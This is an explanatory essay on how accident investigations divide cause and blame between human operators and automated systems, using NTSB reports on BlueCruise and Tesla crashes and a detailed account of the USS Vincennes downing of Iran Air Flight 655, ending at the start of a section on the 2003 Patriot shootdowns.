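# How accident investigations divide blame between operators and automated systems

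## What accident investigations are asked to decide

An accident investigation is an official inquiry into how a death, injury or loss happened. When an automated system was running at the time, investigators have to establish what the system did, what its operator (the person supervising or using it) did, and which of these caused the harm. Armed forces, manufacturers and regulators act on the findings, and the public tends to treat them as a verdict on who was at fault.

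A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024 shows why the question is hard to answer. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving on Interstate 10 at about 75 mph while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, steered and held the speed. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. It was in clear view for 1,300 feet, about twelve seconds at that speed, but neither the Mustang's driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died.

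The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had to rank the factors that may have contributed to the Ford's collision with the stopped Honda. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford's driver spent one of the final five seconds looking at the road and the other four looking at the navigation screen. The car had warned him twice in the preceding half-minute. But its driver-monitoring camera counted even a 0.4-second glance as attention, and each glance restarted the countdown to the next warning. Ford had also programmed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention this. Investigators could not establish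 why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the Texas limit.

### What the machine was meant to do

Whether a machine failed depends on what its makers built it to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and US regulators use the same scale. At Level 0 the human drives, with at most warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, also called partial automation, handles both while the human watches the road throughout; BlueCruise is one example. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still require the human to take over, a Level 4 system does not, and a Level 5 system would work wherever a person could drive.

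SAE acknowledges in its definition of Level 2 that such a system will miss some hazards. A Level 2 car that drives into an obstacle may therefore still have met its specification. Investigators may find that the car performed as designed, but that finding does not establish whether the specification was adequate.

Designers also choose the roads, speeds and conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. They can enforce these limits in software or leave the driver to observe them, and Ford did both. Hands-free BlueCruise engages only on mapped highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps. The hands-on version runs on most roads with suitable lane markings at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB judged well beyond the capabilities of current emergency braking.

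### Five kinds of inquiry

Several bodies may investigate a death like this, and they differ in who runs them and in what they are allowed to conclude.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it may conclude | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military command investigation | An officer whom a senior commander appoints | Findings of fact and opinions, including on individuals' conduct | Superiors endorse or reject the findings; possible discipline, or changes to training and equipment |
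| Advisory board | Experts whom a government department asks for advice | What went wrong with a system and how to improve it | The department takes the advice or leaves it |
| Independent safety board | An agency separate from the regulator, such as the NTSB | Facts, probable cause, contributing factors | Safety recommendations without legal force |
| Product-defect regulator | For US road vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk | Possible recall |
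| Court | A judge, often with a jury | Criminal guilt or civil liability | Punishment or damages |

The US military investigated itself after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. After Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the weapon's performance. Civilian bodies investigate road deaths, and several often investigate the same death at once. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA has been examining BlueCruise since 2025, in parallel with the NTSB.

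A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 led to nearly every kind of civilian investigation and legal proceeding that can follow an accident. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. NTSB investigators reported in July that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. NHTSA opened its own investigation of the crash while continuing a wider defect inquiry that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the woman's family sued both him and Tesla, according to Newsradio WOOD's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026).

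The pedal finding is relevant to all of these proceedings, but it does not decide the recall, the manslaughter charge or the lawsuit. News coverage can blur this distinction. The Florida television station WTXL published AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) with a summary saying that federal investigators held the driver "to blame". In the story itself, Condon (2026) wrote more carefully that the investigators' account of the pedal suggested the software was not at fault. The NTSB had not yet determined a cause, and it does not assign blame.

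### Probable cause without fault

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other forms of transport. The NTSB's formal statement of what caused an accident is called the probable cause. The agency may also list contributing factors, which are conditions that helped cause the accident but rank below the probable cause.

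The Board found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda, due to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed two contributing factors: the inability of the Ford's automation to detect and respond to the stationary car, and the place where the Honda had stopped. The word "inability" describes the vehicle, although Ford had chosen the 65 mph cut-off for its cruise control. In a second BlueCruise crash, which happened in Philadelphia eight days later, the Board named the Ford Motor Company itself and its "inadequate integration" of speed management with the driving system. How prominently a manufacturer appears in a causal statement therefore depends partly on wording.

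None of this is a finding of fault. Under section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and their purpose is not to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". The Board's stated reason is that fault is not relevant to its mission of making transport safer. Its reports, from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) to the Ford report of 2026, still quote an older wording that mentions rights and liabilities but not blame.

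That mission explains why the Ford report gave a driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, yet addressed all six new recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, which would be odd in a verdict. In the NTSB (2026) announcement, the Board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, likewise placed the duty to keep road users safe on manufacturers and federal regulators. Recipients are free to decline the Board's recommendations. In 2017 the Board asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that automated cars should record in a crash, and asked NHTSA to hold manufacturers to that definition. Nine years later it judged the responses to both requests unacceptable, closed them and wrote a new one.

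Other agencies may not take part in the decision on probable cause, but companies may help with the fact-finding. The investigator in charge can make an organisation a "party" if its product was involved and it can supply qualified technical staff, though it may not send a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The NTSB's case page lists the city's police department and Ford as the parties in the San Antonio investigation. Ford's involvement had a good practical reason, because investigators could not have told whether BlueCruise was on without its help. The arrangement also gives the manufacturer a larger role in the investigation than the driver. The driver, whose conduct became the probable cause, was not a party, and the NTSB's investigators did not interview him. They worked from what he had told the police and Ford.

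In section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, Congress also barred the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages over matters in that report. Litigants may still use the investigators' factual reports, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes from the Board's report. Courts can be strict about which document a litigant relies on. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, which Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, but the judge struck out the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The statute's wording covers only civil suits for damages, not criminal trials.

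### Cause, blame and liability

Whether someone caused a death, whether they deserve blame and whether they are legally liable are separate questions, with different answers in the Philadelphia crash. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E on BlueCruise was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. The police report indicated that the Toyota had broken down and that the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, against a legal limit of 0.08. She was also probably using a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators re-created that position, the car's camera classified a driver staring at the phone as looking through the windshield.

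Causal responsibility depends on what made a difference to the outcome. According to the Board, the driver's condition made a difference, and so did her speed, because at 45 mph she would have had a clear view of the Hyundai for nearly eight seconds instead of five. Ford's design also made a difference because it let BlueCruise run without the feature that ties cruising speed to the posted limit, although a driver could have set the car to 65 mph even with that feature on. The Hyundai driver's decision to stop made a difference too, but nobody would blame a person for stopping to help.

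Moral blame therefore requires more than causation. It also depends on what people knew or should have known, how much control they had, and whether they have an excuse. Someone who drives after drinking heavily has little excuse. Ford's engineers, who allowed drivers to set a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit, are harder to judge without knowing what they foresaw and which alternatives they rejected. The NTSB called the implementation deficient but did not address whether anyone was culpable.

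Legal liability depends on the charge or claim and its standard of proof. Prosecutors charged the driver with DUI homicide, and the case was still awaiting a trial date when Newsday carried AP's report on the two crashes. That trial would decide only her guilt. A civil suit over the design would decide whether Ford owed anyone damages, and in many US states a manufacturer can be found liable in such a suit without proof that anyone was careless.

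### What supervising a machine asks of a person

The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention at least partly to overreliance on the automation and complacency about it. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely after coming to rely on it. How harshly to judge complacency depends on whether people are able to do the monitoring.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that nobody can do much of the job that automation leaves to operators. She wrote about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Laboratory vigilance studies indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for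 more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can watch for failures instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm itself breaks.

Taking over from the automation is no easier, because manual skill decays without use and a controller needs time to work out what the process is doing. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. The automation hands back control when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install the automatic system because it outperforms the human, and then ask the human to check its decisions, which she called "an impossible task".

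Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements of its own, and a motorway differs from a chemical plant. The San Antonio driver had set out only about thirty minutes before he crashed, and he was reading a navigation screen, which is different from losing attention while trying to keep watch. But the road is the worse case in one respect, because failures there can develop within seconds. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do for such failures, and that engineers who cannot provide one should not build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

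More recent experiments have tested how well people spot unexpected hazards. The NTSB cites a 2022 study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which participants watched very short clips of road scenes for sudden, obvious hazards. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the hazards. In a 2019 study with hazards in half the scenes, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second of video to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. Because the studies used different methods, comparing them gives only a rough measure of how rarity affects detection. Neither study involved supervising a machine, but both are relevant because good automation rarely needs a human.

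In an older simulator experiment, Horrey and Wickens measured how looking away from the road affected drivers' reactions during manual driving. A hazard appeared just after the driver looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds from collision. Drivers who had glanced inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds reacted in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to react, and collisions became more frequent. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at his screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds.

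The Board still concluded that he had adequate opportunity to see the Honda and at least begin to avoid it, with good reason, because a driver ahead of him had swerved around the same car. That conclusion is compatible with Bainbridge's, since an attentive person could have avoided the Honda even though few people stay attentive through many miles when nothing happens.

The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, except that here the human protects the technology.

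## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled half-hour trip from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. The Vincennes's crew believed the approaching aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

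The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that can track many targets at once and guide missiles to them. Aegis measured the airliner's position, speed and altitude correctly from takeoff to impact. Investigators had to explain why the crew believed something else despite having accurate data in front of them.

Most of the public evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered the inquiry on the day of the downing and gave it to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, his own director of policy and plans. Fogarty's team questioned the crews of the ships involved, held a week of formal hearings and reported on 28 July. The team also had the Vincennes's data tapes, from which analysts at a naval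 weapons laboratory recovered the aircraft's second-by-second path and many of the operators' button presses.

### Before the flight took off

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and commanders afterwards stressed to their captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June 1988 at least one Iranian F-14 moved to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by fighters and airliners, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Fogarty also cited a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 would be entered into the ship's computers under that label regardless of how it flew.

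Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, wrote in his history *The Fog of War* that the Secretary of Defense sent the Vincennes to the Gulf over the objection of the Navy's most senior admiral, and that no Aegis cruiser had operated inside the Gulf before. Fogarty found that the crew had missed two exercises because the ship left early. Ships normally completed these exercises before joining the force in the Gulf, but he judged the crew adequately trained.

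At 9:45 that morning, Iranian time, the ship's helicopter reported that Iranian Revolutionary Guard speedboats had fired on it. The Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats, opened fire at 10:13 and entered Iranian waters in the process. The Airbus took off four minutes into the gunfight, 27 minutes behind schedule.

### Seven minutes in the combat information centre

Captain Will Rogers commanded the ship from its combat information centre, a darkened room with four large screens at the front. His main adviser on air threats, an officer with the radio call sign Golf Whiskey, sat on his left. The operators at consoles included an identification supervisor, who checked what each aircraft's transponder was sending; a tactical information coordinator, who passed on ranges and altitudes; and an anti-air warfare coordinator, who handled the missile controls. They talked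 over a shared voice circuit, which degraded because so many people had joined it, and they had to switch between it and a spare.

The table sets the recorded data beside what the crew did and reported. Distances here and below are in nautical miles.

| Iranian time | Distance and altitude on the tapes | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar picks up the aircraft over the runway; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
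| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Golf Whiskey tells the regional commander that an F-14 is closing and that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
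| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire and orders the crew to point targeting radar at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Warnings continue; late in this minute the crew begin to tell Rogers that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

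Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the boats. When the forward gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Crist noted that Rogers kept his display set to the boats throughout, so he knew about the aircraft only from what he heard.

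Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, commanded the US task force from a flagship in Bahrain. He agreed to the plan to fire provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the description he was relying on or correct Rogers.

The warnings were unlikely to work. The crew sent them on two distress frequencies, addressing an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, or an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty concluded that the wording did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the Navy was calling. He also thought Flight 655's pilot was probably not listening, because the pilot was climbing out of an airport and talking to two sets of controllers. Each US ship in the area had only one radio for the civilian band, tuned to the distress frequency, and retuning it could take more than an hour.

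On 8 June, about a month before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight approaching Dubai. The pilot acknowledged, turned as instructed and immediately had a near miss with another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested, and the US embassy apologised. Twenty days later the task force sent its ships a list of commercial flights for the first time.

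### The signal that made it an F-14

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system in which a ship sends a query and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Both civil and military aircraft answer in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 had a civilian transponder and sent a single Mode III code, 6760, from take-off to impact. But at about 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply of 1100, a code associated with Iranian F-14s in the ship's intelligence.

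Fogarty's explanation depends on how the equipment worked. Aegis sent IFF queries automatically and matched every reply to an aircraft it was tracking. For Flight 655 it recorded only 6760. The supervisor was making his own queries on a separate unit, which accepted replies from one band of distance at a time, called a range gate. When the airliner took off, he "hooked" it, meaning he selected its symbol on his screen, and this set the gate around Bandar Abbas. He left it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The symbol followed the airliner out to sea, but the gate stayed over the airfield because it had to be moved by hand. For part of that time, the unit was therefore accepting replies from the area around the airfield and not from the airliner's new position.

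A reply from the ground at Bandar Abbas might not normally have reached the ship. That morning, however, layers of air near the surface were bending radio waves along the water, an effect called ducting, which greatly extended the range of the ship's sensors. A military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered the supervisor's query, and its code would have appeared on his unit as if it belonged to the aircraft he had selected.

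Nobody ever identified that other aircraft. Crist wrote that the source could not be verified and called the explanation plausible, which seems right. But the explanation is incomplete, because four other operators also remembered seeing a Mode II reply. Fogarty suggested that the supervisor and one of these four might have misread the code of an Iranian military transport, which was sending 11 in Mode I. That aircraft took off at almost the same time as the ship fired its missiles, so it cannot account for a report made at 10:20.

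One false reading led the crew in the room to believe that the aircraft was an F-14. Several people thought that the ship's signals-intelligence team had also reported an F-14, though a member of that team denied it. The tactical information coordinator recalled querying the aircraft again and getting only Mode III, but he still reported it to other ships as an F-14. When an officer said "possible COMAIR", short for commercial air, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. A sailor checked the airline timetable but, Cox wrote, found no flight listed, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

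### A climb that the crew reported as a descent

An aircraft diving towards a ship looks like an attacker rather than an airliner climbing steadily along an airway. According to Fogarty, Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 10:23:45. After that the tactical information coordinator began to report that the aircraft was descending, though it never did. Crist described the coordinator as yelling towards the end. Golf Whiskey passed the report on to Rogers as fact.

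The large screens in front of Rogers showed a map with a symbol for each track, but they could not display altitude in real time. Operators could attach a typed label of up to 24 characters to any symbol, and at about 10:20 one of them labeled this aircraft "F-14". The most prominent display in the room therefore showed the crew's mistaken identification without the radar measurement of altitude that contradicted it.

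Altitude appeared on a small text read-out at each console, along with the aircraft's course, speed, range and codes. The read-out showed only the current altitude, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Golf Whiskey had a read-out directly in front of him but did not look at it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable.

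Fogarty offered several explanations for the false reports. One is that the coordinator may have swapped altitude and range, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. This is plausible because the aircraft was 12 miles away at a little over 12,000 feet at the start of the last minute. A correct count of the distance, "twelve, eleven, ten", would have sounded like a rapid descent to anyone who took it for thousands of feet. Another explanation is that some of the lower altitudes witnesses remembered came from after the missile hit. One operator recalled 7,800 feet, a height the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the hit.

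The better-known explanation is psychological. Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. The two specialists proposed that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. In their account, he believed an F-14 was attacking and expected it to dive, so he perceived a dive. Fogarty accepted that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

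The idea fits the facts, but it is hard to test. The two specialists arrived in Bahrain after the hearings closed. Analysts could not recover what the captain and his senior officers had displayed on their consoles, and Rogers later said nobody had recorded the internal voice circuit. Three other operators supported the coordinator's account of a descent, but they had all been listening to one another. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached their conclusions independently.

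The coordinator was also doing more than his job. He thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was inexperienced and weak, and Fogarty believed that he had taken the lead himself. The tapes suggest that his opinion of his colleague had some basis. In the last two minutes the system repeatedly prompted the anti-air warfare coordinator to select a weapon, and each time he pressed a button marked "engage" or "assign". He pressed the right one, "Standard missile", three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Meanwhile the operator beside the missile controls pressed a button more than twenty times to request a targeting radar, and Aegis rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation.

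This delay affects another piece of evidence against the aircraft. Golf Whiskey recalled that the aircraft appeared to veer towards the Elmer Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to point a targeting radar at it, as if the pilot had reacted to the radar. The tapes show that the aircraft held its course to within a couple of degrees, and the ship's system did not assign it a targeting radar until after the firing key was turned.

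### "Functioned as designed"

Fogarty cleared both the crew and the Aegis system. He concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that the loss of the airliner "was not the result of any negligent or culpable conduct" by US naval personnel. He also found that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", though this does not establish whether the design was adequate. Fogarty added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data for tactical information.

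That last opinion is true in a narrow sense. The tapes recorded an aircraft climbing in a civil airway and sending a civilian code. But to rely on those data alone, Rogers would have had to turn away from a gun battle, select the aircraft on his own console and read a column of numbers. He did not normally use the read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. The ship was organised so that operators read the consoles and reported to the captain. The large screens were the part of Aegis meant for him, and they did not show the aircraft's altitude, which was the information he most needed.

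Fogarty evidently saw this, because his recommendations addressed design faults. He asked the Navy to reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude, and to find a way to make the IFF gate follow whichever aircraft the operator had hooked. The second change would have removed the most likely source of the false F-14 report. He also asked the Navy to find out why the voice circuit had degraded, to review how it trained IFF operators, and to practise telling airliners from attackers in crowded skies.

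Elsewhere in his opinions, he wrote that the Navy's tools for sorting friendly from hostile aircraft had been designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. In the cramped Gulf, he wrote, altitude was therefore "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft meant no harm, but the ship's main displays could not show altitude. His opinion that Aegis worked "as designed" is consistent with his recommendations if it means "as designed for the open ocean", but it is then much weaker praise than it sounds.

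### What the endorsements changed

Crist wrote the first endorsement by Fogarty's superiors on 5 August, and placed more weight on individuals than Fogarty had. He agreed that Rogers had been right to fire, given what he knew, but said Golf Whiskey's performance "leaves room for question". Golf Whiskey was the one person Rogers trusted to evaluate the air threat, and he had accepted junior operators' reports without checking them. A glance at his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist thought Golf Whiskey's last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, may have been pivotal.

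Crist did mention causes above the level of that officer. Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf, moving his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and leaving an inexperienced one at the anti-air coordinator's console. This removed a second check on the operators' reports, which Crist held that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen. Crist also ordered a correction to the instruction that treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, but he did not suggest holding anyone accountable for writing it.

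Crowe's endorsement, dated 18 August, shifted blame towards circumstances and Iran. He wrote that Rogers had faced six problems that he could neither control nor discount: the fight with the boats, the aircraft's departure from a military airfield, its course straight at the ship, its lack of identifying radar emissions, its silence and the shortage of time. Because Iranian boats had started the fight, Crowe called Iran's actions "the proximate cause of this accident" and assigned Iran the principal responsibility, whereas Fogarty had said only that Iran must share responsibility. Crowe accepted overload as an explanation for the American crew's actions but called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency "significantly negligent", although Fogarty had attributed it to the pilot's workload.

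He mainly argued that the crew's errors had not mattered. Without the false F-14 report, the crew would still have faced an unidentified contact that they assumed to be hostile. An attacker can send a civilian code or fly in an airway. He called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake, but thought a correct report was unlikely to have settled the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

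If Crowe was right, a perfect crew with perfect displays would have shot down the airliner too. That would excuse everyone on the ship, but it would make the rules and the decision to operate there look much worse, since any airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas during a skirmish and missed the radio calls would have been in the same danger. There is some reason to doubt Crowe. Rogers had told the regional commander that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited when the aircraft got there because it was giving off none of the radar signals he expected from an attacker. He might have waited longer if he had been given other contrary evidence. Fogarty thought the Aegis data alone might have stopped Rogers, which also implies that the errors mattered.

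Crowe repeated that Aegis "performed as designed" and pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. He blamed geography for the short warning time. But he asked for more design work than Fogarty had. He and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had visited a mock-up of the system, and even to their "inexperienced eyes" it seemed that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the large screens to show the vital data, including whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he wanted further "human engineering" of the displays.

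Crist had issued the only sanction against an individual, a non-punitive letter of censure to Golf Whiskey for failing to make sure that what he told his captain was accurate. Crowe objected that the officer's performance had not been culpable. He added that such a letter is supposed to be a private lesson with no effect on a career, which was hardly possible amid so much publicity. On 19 August Carlucci approved the report and told Crist to withdraw the censure. One public release of the report has the passages about the censure blacked out, but in another the US Department of Defense left most of the wording legible.

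### The track number that changed

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the crew's false reports of a descent with the tapes, and the mismatch was still unexplained when the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the case later that year, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992). This master's thesis by Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, also sets out a rival explanation from Rogers, which concerns a number.

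Ships that work together share their radar pictures over a data link, and each aircraft on the link has a four-digit track number so that all the ships can refer to it the same way. The Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also detected the aircraft and reported it as 4131. Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. It did not alert the operators that the number had changed.

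In Rogers's account, the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship, HMS Manchester, brought that track onto the Vincennes's link. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out accurate data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

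The tapes support part of Rogers's account. In Fogarty's timeline, the Manchester transmitted 4474 as the track number of a friendly aircraft at least a hundred miles to the south-east. In the minute after 10:22, someone at a console called FC-1 selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty nevertheless concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur", because the number 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once. That is correct, but it does not address Rogers's account, which concerns 4474. That number stood for the airliner at 10:17 and for the A-6 at 10:22.

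Dotterway then argued that much of the crew had been seeing the A-6. She plotted 18 altitudes, recalled by 12 crew members, against time and found a weak to moderate correlation of −0.49. When she removed the memories that roughly matched the airliner's real path, along with two outliers, the correlation among the remaining nine strengthened to −0.84. She interpreted this as evidence of a second, descending aircraft, and concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

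This step does not prove much, because removing the memories of a climbing aircraft was bound to make the rest look more like a descent. The result also depends heavily on a single memory, of 12,000 feet at 10:22. Without it, the other eight points, all between 5,500 and 7,800 feet, have a correlation of only about −0.46. Several of those eight could be readings of the airliner as it fell, as Fogarty had suggested.

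Her most interesting evidence is that two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448, while the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit. But both men also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, and Fogarty's timeline gives no speeds for the fall.

The timing also weakens the theory. According to Fogarty's timeline, the A-6's track disappeared from the Vincennes's system forty seconds after the operator called it up. It was therefore gone by about 10:23:45, roughly when the false altitudes began to reach Rogers. Operators who reported a descent in the final half-minute could not have been reading the A-6 from their consoles.

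These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the theory. If someone announced 12,000 feet from the A-6 at 10:22, and the next person looked at the right aircraft and announced 10,000, the crew would have heard an apparent descent of 2,000 feet. People who already expected an attack would have had an apparent measurement to support that belief. The reused track number and scenario fulfillment would then both be part of the explanation. But only Rogers's recollection connects the five seconds at the console with his question. No recording of the circuit exists, and the public report doesn't include any recollection by the FC-1 operator of what he saw or said. Rogers also had a stake in the explanation, and he reviewed the thesis's account of the incident and of his own interpretation before Dotterway submitted it. To his credit, he told her that the track number was only part of the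 explanation.

A quarter of a century later, Cox states the mix-up as fact, including the reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. His listed sources are Fogarty's report and a 2012 history of the US conflict with Iran, so his account gives the theory more authority but no new technical evidence.

Whatever the A-6 contributed, Aegis had a design problem. It changed an aircraft's track number during an engagement without alerting anyone, and the captain kept using the old number. Dotterway argued more broadly that the ship lacked negative feedback, meaning information that would have contradicted a mistaken belief before the crew acted on it. Examples would have been an alert about the new number and an IFF gate that followed its target. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into the gate, but his recommendations on Aegis do not mention track numbers.

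### How far back to look

Fogarty and Crowe both judged Rogers by the situation he faced at 10:17. Cox considered earlier events too and judged him more harshly. In Cox's account, Rogers had repeatedly asked Less for a more active role than air defence. On the morning of 3 July, he took the ship 50 miles off its station towards the strait, and the destroyer squadron's commander ordered him back. When the helicopter's crew reported that they were under fire, Rogers turned round again at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission to fire on the boats.

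Fogarty had found that Rogers applied the rules of engagement correctly, and those rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters while the threat lasted. The Navy initially blacked out the passage about the ship's position, and Crowe told a press conference that the Vincennes had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Some other captains in the area believed that Rogers had got himself into trouble through his own aggressiveness. Their criticism is consistent with the finding that he had few good options in the last four minutes, because it concerns the earlier decisions that put him in that position.

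One of those captains was David Carlson of the Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft with older equipment. He saw that it was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and judged that it was not a threat. His position was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser's crew had better information.

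No one in the chain of command recommended disciplinary action against Rogers, and the Navy awarded him the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case against it at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to compensate the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

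## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft, 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews firing Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard them. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. The military term for killing one's own or allied forces by mistake is fratricide.

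In both 2003 shootdowns, the error began with Patriot's computers, which showed the crews an incoming missile that did not exist. Aboard the Vincennes, by contrast, the computers had measured the airliner's flight correctly and the crew misread the situation. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had to decide how much the soldiers should have doubted a display that the Army had taught them to trust and that they had a minute or less to question.

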